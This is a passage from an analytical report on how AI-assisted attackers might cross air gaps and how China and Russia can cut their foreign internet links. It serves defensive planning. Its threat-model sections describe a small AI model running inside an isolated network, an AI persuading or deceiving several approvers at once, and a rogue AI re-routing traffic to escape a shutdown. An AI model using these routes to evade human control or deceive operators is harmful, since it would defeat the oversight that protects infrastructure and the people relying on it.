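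USB sticks also appear in most of the cases made public since. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a spying group active in a European Union government body from May 2022 to March 2024. Some of the computers it infected collected files, some passed on instructions and others sent the results out. The group had attacked isolated systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019, according to Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe*.

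Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, analyses tools that a North Korean state-backed group was using in December 2025. One tool leaves commands for a particular computer in a hidden folder on a USB stick, then collects the responses when the stick comes back. Another spreads the infection by hiding the owner's files and putting shortcuts with the same names in their place. Park names no isolated network that the tools entered, so the analysis is evidence of what the group can do but doesn't show that a theft succeeded.

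Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that Japan's army received eight counterfeit USB drives during earthquake relief work in March 2024, and that six carried malware. The army required its staff to scan drives on receipt and during use, but the infection lasted until February 2025, when a soldier complained that a computer was slow. Staff had connected the drives to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data.

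Better AI would improve the software on the USB stick. Many of the 17 toolkits relied on flaws that already had fixes, as the ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas explains in Dark Reading's *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems*. He recommends keeping isolated computers up to date so that attackers have to find new flaws. That is still good advice, but updates hinder an attacker less if its AI routinely finds new flaws, as GPT-6 Astra has done in tests.

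AI helps much less with getting a USB stick across the gap, because somebody still has to carry it, and the defender decides how often that happens and which computers accept it. AI doesn't appear in the public accounts of these cases. The malware in Japan got past the scans even though it was of a kind that investigators had previously linked to a Chinese group, so an attacker doesn't need an AI lead to beat checks that fail against known malware.

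### Tampering with supplies

An isolated network occasionally needs new software, and its operators usually trust what the supplier sends. The 2017 Black Hat conference presentation *Exfiltrating Reconnaissance Data From Air-Gapped ICS/SCADA Networks* gives two examples of attackers abusing this trust. The Dragonfly group hid malicious code in updates from three makers of industrial control software. NotPetya, a destructive program, spread through an update to Ukrainian financial software. Attackers can sabotage hardware too. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with Turkish-made power equipment at Natanz's pilot plant, with limited effect.

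An attacker with a lead in AI may gain the most by going through a software supplier. The isolated network has no connection to attack, but its supplier has an office network, remote staff and a website. The attacker can use its best model there, with a live connection, for as long as it likes. It then has to hide a change among perhaps millions of lines of code, a task that suits a model good at programming. The customer's own staff carry the change across the air gap when they install the update. They can check the update's digital signature, but that only proves the update came from the supplier. If the attacker changed the code before the supplier signed it, the signature will still be genuine.

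None of these examples involved AI, and there is no public case from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI model broke into a supplier to reach an isolated network. The argument rests on what models can do to connected networks in tests. It is also limited by the customer's control over when to install updates. A utility that has already isolated itself may install nothing for three months, and an attacker who tampers with an update during that time gets no further until the utility resumes updates.

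### Covert channels and the speed of a connection

Researchers have found many ways to make an isolated computer give off signals that a nearby receiver can pick up. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one that uses changes in a USB port's power, which can affect how a phone charges. In July 2026 researchers at Shandong University presented TrojPix, which makes tiny changes to the image on a screen so that the video cable radiates a radio signal. *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (SC Media, 2026) reports a peak speed of 8.1 megabits per second, far faster than earlier channels of this kind.

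Both methods need malicious code already on the computer, and TrojPix only carries data out. The receiver also has to be close by. ESET found no confirmed case of a real attack that used such a channel. At least one government has been interested, though. Documents leaked by the former American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden describe Cottonmouth, a radio transmitter hidden in USB equipment that exchanges data with malicious software on an isolated computer.

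A channel's usefulness depends on what the attacker wants to send. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-kilobyte command (8,000 bits) crosses in 8 seconds, while a large AI model of 100 gigabytes (800 billion bits) takes about 25 years. The table adds a small model of 4 gigabytes and compares this channel with TrojPix at its peak speed and with a USB stick. TrojPix cannot carry anything into an air-gapped system, so its figures only illustrate what its speed would mean.

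| Path | 1-kilobyte command | 4-gigabyte model | 100-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits per second | 8 seconds | About 1 year | About 25 years |
| 8.1 megabits per second | About a thousandth of a second | 66 minutes | 27 hours |
| USB stick | The next time someone carries it in | The same | The same |

A slow channel therefore keeps a large model out but does little to stop an attacker who has already planted code inside and only needs to send it commands. Eight seconds is fast enough to send that code a command to open a circuit breaker. Limiting the speed of leaks protects large collections of secrets much better than it protects equipment from sabotage. A defender worried about sabotage has to block the channel completely, for example by shielding the room, replacing video cables with optical fibre or keeping strangers out of radio range.

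A USB stick that carries 100 gigabytes across the gap every day averages about 9.3 megabits per second, which is more than TrojPix's peak. But replies are slow, and this matters most when an intruder is finding its way through an unfamiliar network. The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's test attack on a simulated company, takes 32 steps. If every step needed one answer from outside and staff carried a stick across once a week, the attack would take more than seven months, and each trip would give someone another chance to notice it.

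### Replacing the operator

A clever attacker can reduce the number of trips by preparing for several outcomes in advance. Suppose each step can turn out in three ways, and each calls for a different next move. Four steps give 81 possible sequences, and an AI model could easily write instructions for them all. If each trip covered four steps, the 32-step attack would need eight trips and take about two months. But all 32 steps together give almost 2 million billion sequences, which is too many to prepare for, so in a long attack on an unfamiliar network, something has to make decisions on the spot.

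That could be a small AI model running on the target's own computers. The 4-gigabyte model in the table might have 8 billion parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned), each taking up half a byte. It would fit on any modern USB stick and run, slowly, on a good office computer. A 100-gigabyte model would fit on a larger stick but need more memory than most office or control-room computers have.

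Running a model also makes an intruder easier to notice, because it takes up memory and processor time. The infection in Japan was discovered because a single computer had become slow. A model would be hardest to notice on a server that already runs AI. A bank or ministry that has cut itself off from foreign AI services may well replace them with such servers, which an intruder could then use.

Dubber and Lazar (2025) reviewed progress towards an AI weapon that plans and carries out a whole attack in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. In June 2025 they found tools for every stage, but judged the ability to make independent decisions in the final stage to be the weakest. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a complete system. They expect states to want one, partly because it could strike back after its owner had lost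 internet access.

Part of that gap has since closed in the laboratory. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy test network without human help in every run. But it is a leading model that runs in a data centre, so the result is weak evidence of what a model small enough for an office computer could do. Downloadable models lag closed ones only briefly, but the best are generally much too large for an office computer. No known attack on an isolated network has run a model inside it. That development would weaken air gaps most, because an intruder could adapt without waiting for the next USB stick.

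### Limits that bind every attacker

Some obstacles remain however intelligent the attacker is. In the 2025 paper *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, an American think tank, propose that physics, information theory and the difficulty of certain computations could support safeguards that work even against superintelligence. They call this a hypothesis and don't promise perfect protection. The safeguards would aim to make an attack slower, more expensive and more likely to be noticed.

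In their example, Alice and Bob exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. Alice and Bob add defences as AIvan becomes more capable. They take their keys offline, shield their equipment so that no radio signals escape, and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a *one-time pad*, a random key as long as the message, which they destroy after one use.

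A one-time pad puts a firm limit on what a smarter attacker can gain. Suppose Alice sends one letter after shifting it along the alphabet by a random number of places from 0 to 25, and AIvan intercepts a Q. The original could be any letter, since each letter has exactly one shift that turns it into Q, and all shifts are equally likely. Greater intelligence would not help AIvan, because the Q contains no information about the original letter. The same holds for a long message if every letter has its own random shift.

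Ordinary encryption offers a weaker guarantee. It uses a short key, and an attacker could in principle try every possible key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a machine testing a billion billion keys per second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all. But that assumes there is no faster method, and nobody has proved this for the ciphers in everyday use.

Even a proven limit on computation may matter less than it seems. Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that hard computations need not keep AI weak, because a small advantage in intelligence can bring a large advantage in practice. For example, finding the best path through a company network might take impossibly long, but an attacker needs only one path that works.

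A one-time pad also has practical weaknesses. Somebody has to deliver the key in advance, probably on a disk, which brings back the risks of removable media. The key can at least be a manageable size. A 100-gigabyte disk holds enough to encrypt a 1,000-bit-per-second control line for 25 years, the same time a 100-gigabyte model would need to cross that line. The pad keeps messages secret, but detecting whether anyone has altered them takes a separate check, which uses up more of the key. Neither the pad nor the check protects the computers at the two ends, so an attacker that controls the computer sending commands to a substation can send correctly encrypted orders to cut the power.

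Human attackers have already beaten several of these safeguards. Stuxnet crossed the air gap at Natanz, and a shielded room doesn't help if someone talks an employee into opening the door. This is consistent with Vermeer and Heitzenrater's argument, since they only claim that such barriers make attacks harder. The air gap at Natanz did make the attackers work for years and arguably limited what they achieved. But much of that work was expert labour, which AI makes cheaper. Their argument also depends on defenders noticing an attack in time to respond. This is its weakest part, because intruders in isolated networks have gone unnoticed for years.

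Safeguards also need repeated testing against whatever the attacker can do, and if AI improves quickly, the results will soon be out of date. If the Institute's February 2026 trend continues, the length of hacking task a model can handle would grow about 34-fold in the two years a ministry might need to design, buy and install a new system. This is another reason to prefer removing a cable to installing a software filter, which may need replacing whenever a better model appears.

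### Persuading the people in between

An AI that cannot get past the physical or mathematical barriers can target the staff instead. It might pose as a manager or supplier, or offer an engineer a bribe. Vermeer and Heitzenrater acknowledge this possibility but consider the method unreliable, because people may refuse or report the attempt. They recommend requiring several people to approve any sensitive action, or dividing a password among them so that no one can use it alone.

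There is little direct evidence on how well an AI could persuade someone to bridge an air gap, and no known crossing has involved an AI doing so. Dubber and Lazar cite work showing that language models can write deceptive emails that get past spam filters, but persuading a trained operator to connect an isolated network is much harder. In the early 2000s the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky ran an informal experiment in which he played an AI locked in a box and tried to talk another person into letting it out. He often succeeded. This suggests that a single gatekeeper is a poor safeguard, but the persuader was human and the gatekeepers were volunteers with no real power station to protect.

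Requiring several people to agree makes an attack harder because the attacker's chances of fooling each person multiply. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of fooling any one person, and three people must agree, the chance of fooling all three is 0.1 percent, provided their decisions are independent. Failed attempts also carry a risk for the attacker. If each person has a 45 percent chance of reporting the approach, the chance that at least one will report it is about 83 percent, so the attacker probably won't get many tries at a single site.

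The odds are worse for the defender across a whole country. If an attacker tried the same thing at 1,000 sites and nobody warned the others, the chance of at least one success would be 63 percent. In practice, early reports would put the other sites on guard. One success might be enough to steal a secret or cause a local blackout, but not to cripple a national grid.

A more serious problem is that the three decisions may not be independent. Suppose half of each person's 10 percent risk comes from a trick that would fool all three, such as a forged order from the ministry or a false reading on a shared screen. The attacker then succeeds about 5 percent of the time, 50 times as often as if the decisions were independent. Adding more people barely lowers that risk. With ten approvers it would still be about 5 percent, compared with one in 10 billion if their decisions were independent.

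A more intelligent attacker would therefore look for something the approvers have in common and use it to deceive them all. Stuxnet did this without AI. Its replayed sensor readings could mislead everyone in the control room at once and keep the alarm software from raising an alarm. The engineers who carried it in didn't need to be persuaded, because they thought they were doing their normal jobs. Requiring two engineers to approve each file would hardly have helped if both had checked an infected file on the same kind of computer and seen nothing wrong.

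The people who approve an action should therefore use different sources of information. One might call the person who supposedly gave the order, on a number already on file, while another reads a mechanical gauge beside the machine. At Natanz, a control-room screen that got rotor speeds from the infected controllers would have shown the normal speed throughout the attack. Langner thinks the staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the rotors slow down if they had taken off their ear protection.

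## Cutting a country's foreign links: the methods and China's controls

Isolating power stations and hospitals one at a time takes years, and most of a country's computers will never have an isolation plan. Cutting the country's foreign links disconnects all of them from foreign networks at once, but it does not remove code that an attacker has already planted.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, called autonomous systems, each run by a telecoms company, university or other organisation. A country's foreign links are the points where its networks connect to networks abroad. A government can break them by withdrawing routes, controlling the directory of names, filtering traffic or disconnecting equipment.

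### Four methods

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. Suppose a telecoms company called Northtel serves a country's hospitals. Northtel announces to a neighbouring foreign network that it can deliver traffic to the hospitals' addresses, and the announcement passes from network to network until computers all over the world can reach the hospitals. If Northtel withdraws the announcement, routers abroad lose the route and discard anything addressed to the hospitals.

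Withdrawal alone blocks only incoming traffic. Northtel's routers still have routes to foreign networks, so a malicious program in a hospital could keep sending files abroad as long as it needed no reply. Northtel therefore has to delete those routes as well. Even then, the cable still works, and anyone who controlled a router at each end could set up a new route by hand. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) warns that a very capable AI might do this on systems it controlled.

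A government can block names instead of routes by controlling the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that matches names to numerical addresses. If it orders internet providers to answer queries about domestic names only, a user who types a foreign name gets an error. The change takes time because computers store recent answers. Vermeer estimates that if all 13 root servers at the top of the worldwide directory went down, most lookups would fail after about a day. Blocking names hinders ordinary users more than attackers, since a malicious program can carry a numerical address and skip the lookup. The directory matters more for keeping domestic services running, because without a domestic copy, a country's own websites may become unreachable at home once the foreign links are cut.

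Filtering equipment at the border inspects traffic and blocks whatever breaks its rules. It is the most precise method because it can enforce a *whitelist*, a list of the only sites, services or users allowed through. But each entry on the list is a possible way in for an attacker. If hospitals may still use a foreign drug database, an attacker who breaks into the database can reach the hospitals over the permitted connection.

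Finally, staff can unplug or switch off equipment where cables enter the country, or at internet exchange points, the buildings where many networks connect. Even a skilled hacker can't send data through an unplugged cable. Vermeer cites an estimate that undersea cables carry more than 99 percent of internet traffic between continents, so an island state has few sites to visit, while a country with long land borders has more.

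The times in the table are rough, and assume that the government has prepared its orders and knows who will carry them out.

| Method | Time to take effect | Time to reverse | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing BGP routes | Minutes | Minutes | Routes that someone sets up by hand over the same cables |
| Controlling DNS | Hours to a day | Minutes to hours | Anything that uses a numerical address |
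| Filtering at gateways | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes | Traffic that the rules permit or fail to recognise |
| Disconnecting cables or exchange points | Minutes to hours | Hours if unplugged, often weeks if someone has severed an undersea cable | Nothing on that cable, but everything on links that nobody listed |

### What gets past all four

Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) lists workarounds that people have used during shutdowns, with varying success: Starlink satellite terminals, foreign SIM cards near borders, mesh networks (in which devices pass messages directly to one another) and virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic and hide its destination. A VPN needs a working connection, so it can get around a filter but not a physical disconnection. A satellite terminal can bypass the country's own foreign links because the satellite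 can relay its signal to the ground in another country. A phone with a foreign SIM card can use a mast across the border. Further inland, it has to roam on a domestic operator's network, and the government can order that operator to stop carrying its data abroad.

Most people have none of these options, which is good enough for a censor who wants to stop millions of people from reading something. But an attacker needs only one working path, and an agent who connected a satellite terminal to the right office network would provide it.

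China's shutdown of Xinjiang lasted much longer than most. The authorities disconnected the region of more than 20 million people after deadly riots in its capital, Urumqi, in July 2009. A teacher there told CNN (2019) that access to everything outside disappeared between 3am and 8 or 9am. Tech Wire Asia's *China says Internet fully restored in Xinjiang* reports that full service resumed on 14 May 2010, ten months later.

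The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Trapped in A Virtual Cage* reports that the authorities also cut text messages and long-distance calls. Calls to other Chinese cities must have worked for some of that time, because a resident writing on Far West China got online by dialling up through a Beijing number. Others phoned a friend in Beijing, who held the handset against a second phone connected to someone abroad. VPNs were useless, and satellite links cost more than 10,000 yuan. Even a dial-up line would be fast enough to send commands to planted code, though not to bring in a large AI model.

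The authorities restored internet access in Xinjiang in stages, in effect by whitelist. According to China Daily (2014), services such as banking, securities trading and school enrolment came back first, followed by limited access to two state news sites in late December and two commercial news portals in January. The Taipei Times (2010) reported that companies could apply for internet access, but only on weekdays. One family drove half a day to the neighbouring province every weekend so that their son could email his applications to study abroad. Xinjiang could still use banks and telephone exchanges elsewhere in China, whereas a country that cuts its own foreign links must rely on what it has at home.

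### How China's network meets the world

To cut every link, a government has to know where the links are and have someone at each one who will obey. Chinese law helps with both by allowing companies to provide international communications only through gateways that the authorities have approved, according to Xinhua's *China approves establishment of international communications gateway exchanges in 4 cities* (2024). For 30 years after China's first full internet connection in 1994, these gateways were only in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. In July 2024 the industry ministry licensed the three big state-owned operators, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, to open gateways in Nanning, Qingdao, Kunming and Haikou. These were the first additions outside the original three cities, according to the Qingdao newspaper Guanhai (2024).

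Leyba, Edwards and colleagues (2019), in *Borders and Gateways*, measured how concentrated each country's international internet routes are in a few border networks. They simulated the likely route between every pair of networks in the world, then calculated the share of a country's cross-border routes that each of its border networks carried. A country's score is 1/*j*, where *j* is the smallest number of border networks that together carry more than a chosen share of the routes, usually 90 percent. In January 2018 one Chinese network could control more than 80 percent of China's international routes and two could control more than 90 percent, so *j* was 2. In the United States, Brazil and Russia, the largest border network in each country carried only about 10 percent, so reaching 90 percent would take at least nine.

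*Mapping Local Internet Control*, an older study by Roberts and Larochelle, counted the networks needed to connect 90 percent of a country's internet addresses. China needed four and Russia 36, although China had about eight times as many addresses.

These figures are a better measure of a state's ability to censor than of its ability to defend itself. Leyba and colleagues counted every route equally, however much traffic it carried, and an attacker could use any route in the remaining 10 percent. The chance of a complete cut depends on how many organisations have to act. If each one has a 99 percent chance of cutting its links correctly and on time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is 97 percent for three organisations and about 5 percent for 300.

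The Great Firewall, China's system for filtering international traffic, sits behind the gateways. *Large-scale Spatiotemporal Characterization of Inconsistencies in the World's Largest Firewall* (2014) found that most of the filtering it tested happened about two steps inside the border, in the national backbone, presumably at the large exchange point in Beijing. The firewall checks the names in DNS queries and unencrypted web requests, as well as the site name that a browser normally sends unencrypted at the start of an encrypted connection. When it finds a banned name, it sends both computers forged *reset* packets, which ordinary software treats as an instruction from the other side to close the connection.

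DomainTools' *Inside the Great Firewall Part 2* (2025) analysed a 500-gigabyte leak of internal files and described a modular system that enforces its rules centrally. A government with such a system could distribute a new rule in an emergency without sending instructions to hundreds of separate companies.

Blocking has also made Chinese people more dependent on domestic services. Leyba and colleagues point out that blocking Twitter and WhatsApp pushed users towards Weibo and WeChat, where the companies censor content themselves. Cutting foreign links would therefore disrupt daily life less than in a country that relies on American services. CircleID (2019) reported an analysis by the software company Oracle, which detected no foreign carriers inside China and concluded that the country could leave the global internet and keep its domestic connections. Oracle also found that about 63 percent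 of measured routes into China came through the United States, so China's main rival could watch or cut many of them from its own side.

Having few gateways also concentrates the risk, because one bad rule or faulty device can affect the whole country.

### The 74 minutes of 20 August 2025

At about 00:34 Beijing time on 20 August 2025, China's Great Firewall began sending forged reset packets to break every connection on port 443 between China and the rest of the world, whatever site the user wanted. Wu (2025) measured the block while it was happening and published the results in *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025* on Great Firewall Report, a site where researchers monitor the firewall. A port number shows which service a packet is for, and 443 is the standard one for encrypted web pages. Port 22, which administrators use to log in to computers remotely,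 still worked, as did port 80 for unencrypted pages and several others.

A connection normally begins with a request from one computer and a reply from the other. When Wu connected from Beijing to a server abroad, the request triggered three forged resets and the server's reply triggered three more. When the connection came from abroad, only the Chinese server's reply triggered forged resets. A request from abroad to a Chinese address with no service running triggered no resets.

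Wu's recording shows that the block was limited, because the firewall added forged packets without removing the real ones. The first forged packets reached the computer in Beijing 7 milliseconds after it sent its greeting. The foreign server's genuine reply still arrived about a tenth of a second later, but the computer had already closed the connection. Two computers with software that ignored resets might have stayed connected throughout.

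CircleID reported that users in China could not reach most foreign websites, and that Apple and Tesla services that rely on servers abroad were interrupted. China has domestic substitutes for most foreign services, but an hour's interruption was enough to expose some of its remaining dependencies. The interruption happened in the middle of the night, though, so it is weak evidence of how China would cope with weeks of isolation.

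The block had ended by 01:48. Nobody has publicly established its cause, and there was no obvious political trigger. Known firewall devices send three identical resets, but during this block certain fields increased by one from each reset to the next. Wu concludes that the resets came from either a new device or a known one in a new or misconfigured state. The evidence is limited because Wu had one vantage point inside China and began a scan of all 65,535 ports just as the block ended.

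Either an engineer's mistake or a test of an emergency cut would fit these observations. In both cases, China evidently has equipment that can disrupt most of its encrypted web traffic with the outside world and restore it in little more than an hour. This block would have been a poor defence against hackers, because it left the usual port for remote login open and an intruder can easily set a program to use a different port.

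### Foreign intruders behind the firewall

China built the firewall to control what its citizens read and say. The firewall has done little to keep spies out, and the best evidence of this is China's own accusations that other countries have spied on it.

In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused America's National Security Agency (NSA) of hacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's standard time. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Says It Found Evidence of US Cyber Attack on State Agency* (2025), the ministry said the attacks began on 25 March 2022 with employees' phones. It alleged that from 18 April 2023 the NSA used stolen logins to enter the centre's computers. Fortune (2025) adds that the phones were a foreign brand with flaws in its messaging service, and that the ministry counted 42 hacking tools. *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper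 with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025) reports the ministry's warning that an attack on the time service could have caused power cuts, financial disruption and failed space launches.

The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* notes that Western commentators see such claims by China as attempts to deflect criticism of Chinese hacking. Two months earlier, agencies from more than a dozen countries had blamed three Chinese technology companies for spying campaigns.

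But the accusations go back years and concern more than one attacker. In September 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the NSA of tens of thousands of attacks, including one on a public research university, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2022). Earlier that year the Chinese firm Pangu Lab described an operation it had first noticed in 2013. Schneier on Security's *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation* (2022) reports that Pangu traced the operation using leaked NSA tools, which makes this claim easier to check than most. Pangu counted more than 287 targets in 45 countries over more than ten years.

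Segal's *OceanLotus* describes a Chinese company's report on a group that had spied on Chinese maritime agencies, research institutes and shipping companies for at least three years. Western security companies have since linked the group to Vietnam, so a country can get past China's firewall without being a superpower.

The firewall screens for forbidden content, and little in these operations would have resembled it. Traffic from a phone's messaging service looks ordinary, and an intruder's login with a stolen password looks like an employee's. Blocking American addresses would not have helped much either, since the attackers in Pangu's account used a victim's computer in Japan as a relay.

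A complete cut would have worked better than a filter. By the ministry's dates, almost 13 months passed between the first attack on the phones and the first use of the stolen logins. If China had disconnected during that time, the logins would have been useless from abroad, though an attacker who already controlled another computer inside the country could still have used them. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to countering threats from inside the country as well as outside it, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

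Attackers can also target the filtering equipment itself. GFW Report's *The Great Firewall of China Has Evolved its QUIC Censorship Capabilities* describes how the firewall gained the ability to inspect QUIC, a newer protocol for encrypted web traffic. The researchers also found a flaw that outsiders could have used to make connections fail, and they reported it to the Chinese authorities. An attacker with a lead in AI would be better at finding more such flaws, and the leaked files would help it understand the equipment. There is no publicly known case of an AI model breaking into the firewall. If one gained control of the central rules, it could open the border to an attack or close it when China most needed its foreign links.

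### Cutting off one country and shutting down the whole internet

In a RAND paper, Vermeer examines whether the United States, acting alone and at short notice, could shut down the global internet to stop an AI outside human control from copying itself around the world. That would be much harder than cutting one country's foreign links.

Withdrawing BGP routes everywhere would require control of nearly all the Tier 1 networks, the largest international carriers, and most of these are probably based outside the United States. DNS looks more manageable, because nine of the 12 organisations that run the root servers have US headquarters, but a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead. Physical disconnection would have to cover more than 1,500 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points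 and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but that a complete physical shutdown would be impossible in any useful time. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain.

A government has legal power over the networks on its own territory. Vermeer mentions in passing that forcing the American Tier 1 carriers to withdraw their routes might isolate the United States from the rest of the world, though it would not shut down the internet elsewhere. National disconnection also has a more modest aim than a global shutdown, which a rogue AI could survive if any copy kept working. A rival's AI can keep running in its own data centres as long as it cannot reach the defender's computers.

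Vermeer adds that a successful shutdown would only contain a rogue AI, and that people would then have to remove it from infected systems without the internet to coordinate their work. A single country that cut its foreign links would face the same problem if an attacker had already installed an AI model on servers inside its borders. The cut would separate the model from its owner but leave it connected to every domestic system still online.

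## Russia's tests of a national internet

Unlike China, which has sent its international traffic through a few gateways since the 1990s, Russia developed networks with many separate connections abroad. In 2019 its government began turning them into a *national internet*, a domestic network that can keep working after the country cuts its foreign links. Since then it has held several isolation exercises and, by one count, switched off mobile internet tens of thousands of times, but little of this experience involved an attacker.

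### The sovereign internet law

The legal basis for the tests is Law 90-FZ of May 2019, known as the sovereign internet law, which amended two older laws. Most of it took effect on 1 November 2019. *Country Focus Report* (Markovski and Trepykhalin, 2021), written for the organisation that coordinates the worldwide DNS, quotes an official memorandum that justified the law by citing the "aggressive nature" of America's 2018 cyber strategy.

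Russia's "sovereign internet" law requires filtering equipment inside operators' networks. Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator, supplies the equipment free of charge and controls it. The equipment can use deep packet inspection, examining passing data to identify which service it belongs to, then letting it through, slowing it down or discarding it. *Deciphering Russia's "Sovereign Internet Law"* (Epifanova, 2020) explains that encryption hides a message's contents but not its destination. The equipment can therefore detect that someone is using YouTube, but not which video they are watching.

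Roskomnadzor had learned in 2018 that blocking by address was too crude, when it tried to ban the messaging app Telegram by blocking millions of numerical internet addresses. According to *The Slow Death of the Russian Internet* (Peterstam, 2026), supermarket scanners, ticket bookings and even government websites failed, while Telegram mostly kept working. Roskomnadzor first used the new boxes in 2021, to slow Twitter down until images and links took minutes to load.

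The law also lets Roskomnadzor take central control of traffic if the authorities declare a threat. It can then tell operators which routes to use and forbid them to send domestic messages through foreign networks. Without such orders, cutting the foreign links could break connections inside the country. An email from Vladivostok to Moscow might normally pass through a foreign network because that route is cheaper, and it would need a domestic route before the foreign one closed. Owners of cross-border lines must report what each line is for and what equipment is on it, which helps the state find the links it would need to cut.

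Russia's national DNS is meant to keep Russian domain names working if foreign DNS servers become unreachable. Large operators had to use it from January 2021. Every organisation that runs an autonomous system also has to take part in regular exercises.

### Thousands of operators

Russia has roughly 3,500 telecoms operators, according to Mikhail Klimarev of the Internet Protection Society, a Russian campaign group, in an article circulated by the Dutch government's mailing service. Most have no foreign links of their own, but Epifanova counted more than 40 providers on the country's borders and found no large choke points. The authorities did not know about some of the places where traffic crossed the border. If each of 40 providers had a 99 percent chance of cutting its links correctly, the chance that all succeeded would be 67 percent, compared with 97 percent for China's three big operators.

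*Charting Censorship Resilience and Global Internet Reachability* (2024), a study of several countries, found that as few as 20 border networks could block up to half of a country's outbound routes, regardless of the country's size. That can be enough for a censor, but an attacker could still use the remaining routes.

Russia uses filtering boxes to get around this problem. Once they are installed, the regulator can send them one command and doesn't need thousands of companies to act. FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026) describes this as a long shift from blocking by individual providers to central control. However, the boxes can't filter traffic on a line that bypasses them.

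### The exercises of 2019 to 2024

The first exercise ended on 23 December 2019. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Internet Is Ready for Isolation, Officials Say After Partial Shutdown* (2019) reports that it took several days and used specially designated networks. Alexei Sokolov, the deputy communications minister, said operators and government agencies were ready. Russia had not disconnected from the global internet, however. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, the ministry had described the work as research on "selected segments, stands, and training grounds". One part rehearsed threats to the power sector. JAMnews' *Russian internet isolation exercises cause malfunction in airports* blamed the exercise for a failure that forced several airlines to check in passengers by hand that day, but no official confirmed this.

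This exercise produced the only published measurement of an attack. The Moscow Times cites a ministry presentation, first reported by the newspaper Vedomosti, on attacks against SS7 and Diameter, two systems that phone networks use to set up calls, deliver texts and handle roaming. A simulated intruder succeeded in 62.5 percent of the SS7 attacks and 50 percent of the Diameter attacks. The defence did poorly, but cutting the country's internet links would not necessarily protect phone networks. Since 62.5 percent is five-eighths, the test may also have included as few as eight SS7 attacks, and the true success rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 90 percent.

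The government planned four more exercises for 2020. One was to test how the network performs when parts of it fail, and another was to develop tools against attacks on BGP. Markovski and Trepykhalin found that by January 2021 the pandemic had postponed two of the four, unfinished legislation had stopped a third, and the BGP exercise was still pending.

The next well-known test took place on the night of 4–5 July 2023. Realnoe Vremya's *Russia tightens control over the internet*, citing sources of the Russian business outlet RBC, describes it as a check of how the network would cope with complete disconnection from abroad. Roskomnadzor called it a success. Four of the largest operators, Rostelecom, MTS, MegaFon and Beeline, offered no confirmation. A single night is too short a test, and nobody published a list of the links that went down or the services that failed, so the regulator's verdict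 cannot be checked.

Far more is known about the exercise of 6–7 December 2024, because it affected the public. In mid-November, Roskomnadzor had announced an exercise without saying where or when it would take place. It then cut off users in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia, three mainly Muslim republics in the North Caucasus. Users lost access to YouTube, Google, WhatsApp and Telegram, even with VPNs. The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test ‘sovereign internet’* (2024) cites the monitoring group NetBlocks, which measured almost 24 hours of disruption in Dagestan. A local provider said it knew about the complaints but could not influence the situation, which is consistent with central control by the regulator.

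Some services of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, failed too, and heise online's *Test* reports that other domestic websites became unreachable. The regulator had said it wanted to find out whether key foreign and domestic services would survive deliberate outside interference. By that standard the exercise was at least a partial failure. The public accounts do not explain why domestic services broke, but a likely reason is that many Russian apps depend on something abroad, such as a map, a piece of web code or a server that sends notifications to phones. The exercise was still useful, because engineers can fix such dependencies once a test has exposed them.

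However, the exercise only loosely simulated national isolation. The three republics apparently stayed connected to the rest of Russia, whose own foreign links remained open. Throughout the exercise, an attacker who already controlled a computer in Moscow could have used it to reach one in Dagestan.

Peterstam also mentions a blackout in parts of Dagestan and Chechnya in October 2023, after a mob stormed Makhachkala airport, and says a local provider called it an exercise in disconnecting from the foreign internet. The date may be wrong, because the provider's explanation closely resembles the official account of the December 2024 exercise. If the date is right, the blackout would be a separate, earlier test.

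### Emergency powers since March 2026

A government decree that expands on the 2019 law came into force on 1 March 2026 and runs until March 2032. The Moscow Times' *After Expanding Online Control, Lawmaker Insists Russia Will Stay Connected* (2025) lists the events that can trigger central control: large outages, cyberattacks, failures of critical infrastructure and the loss of access to domestic or foreign networks. Realnoe Vremya also lists the spread of banned information, so central control could follow the spread of a banned video as well as an attack on a power station.

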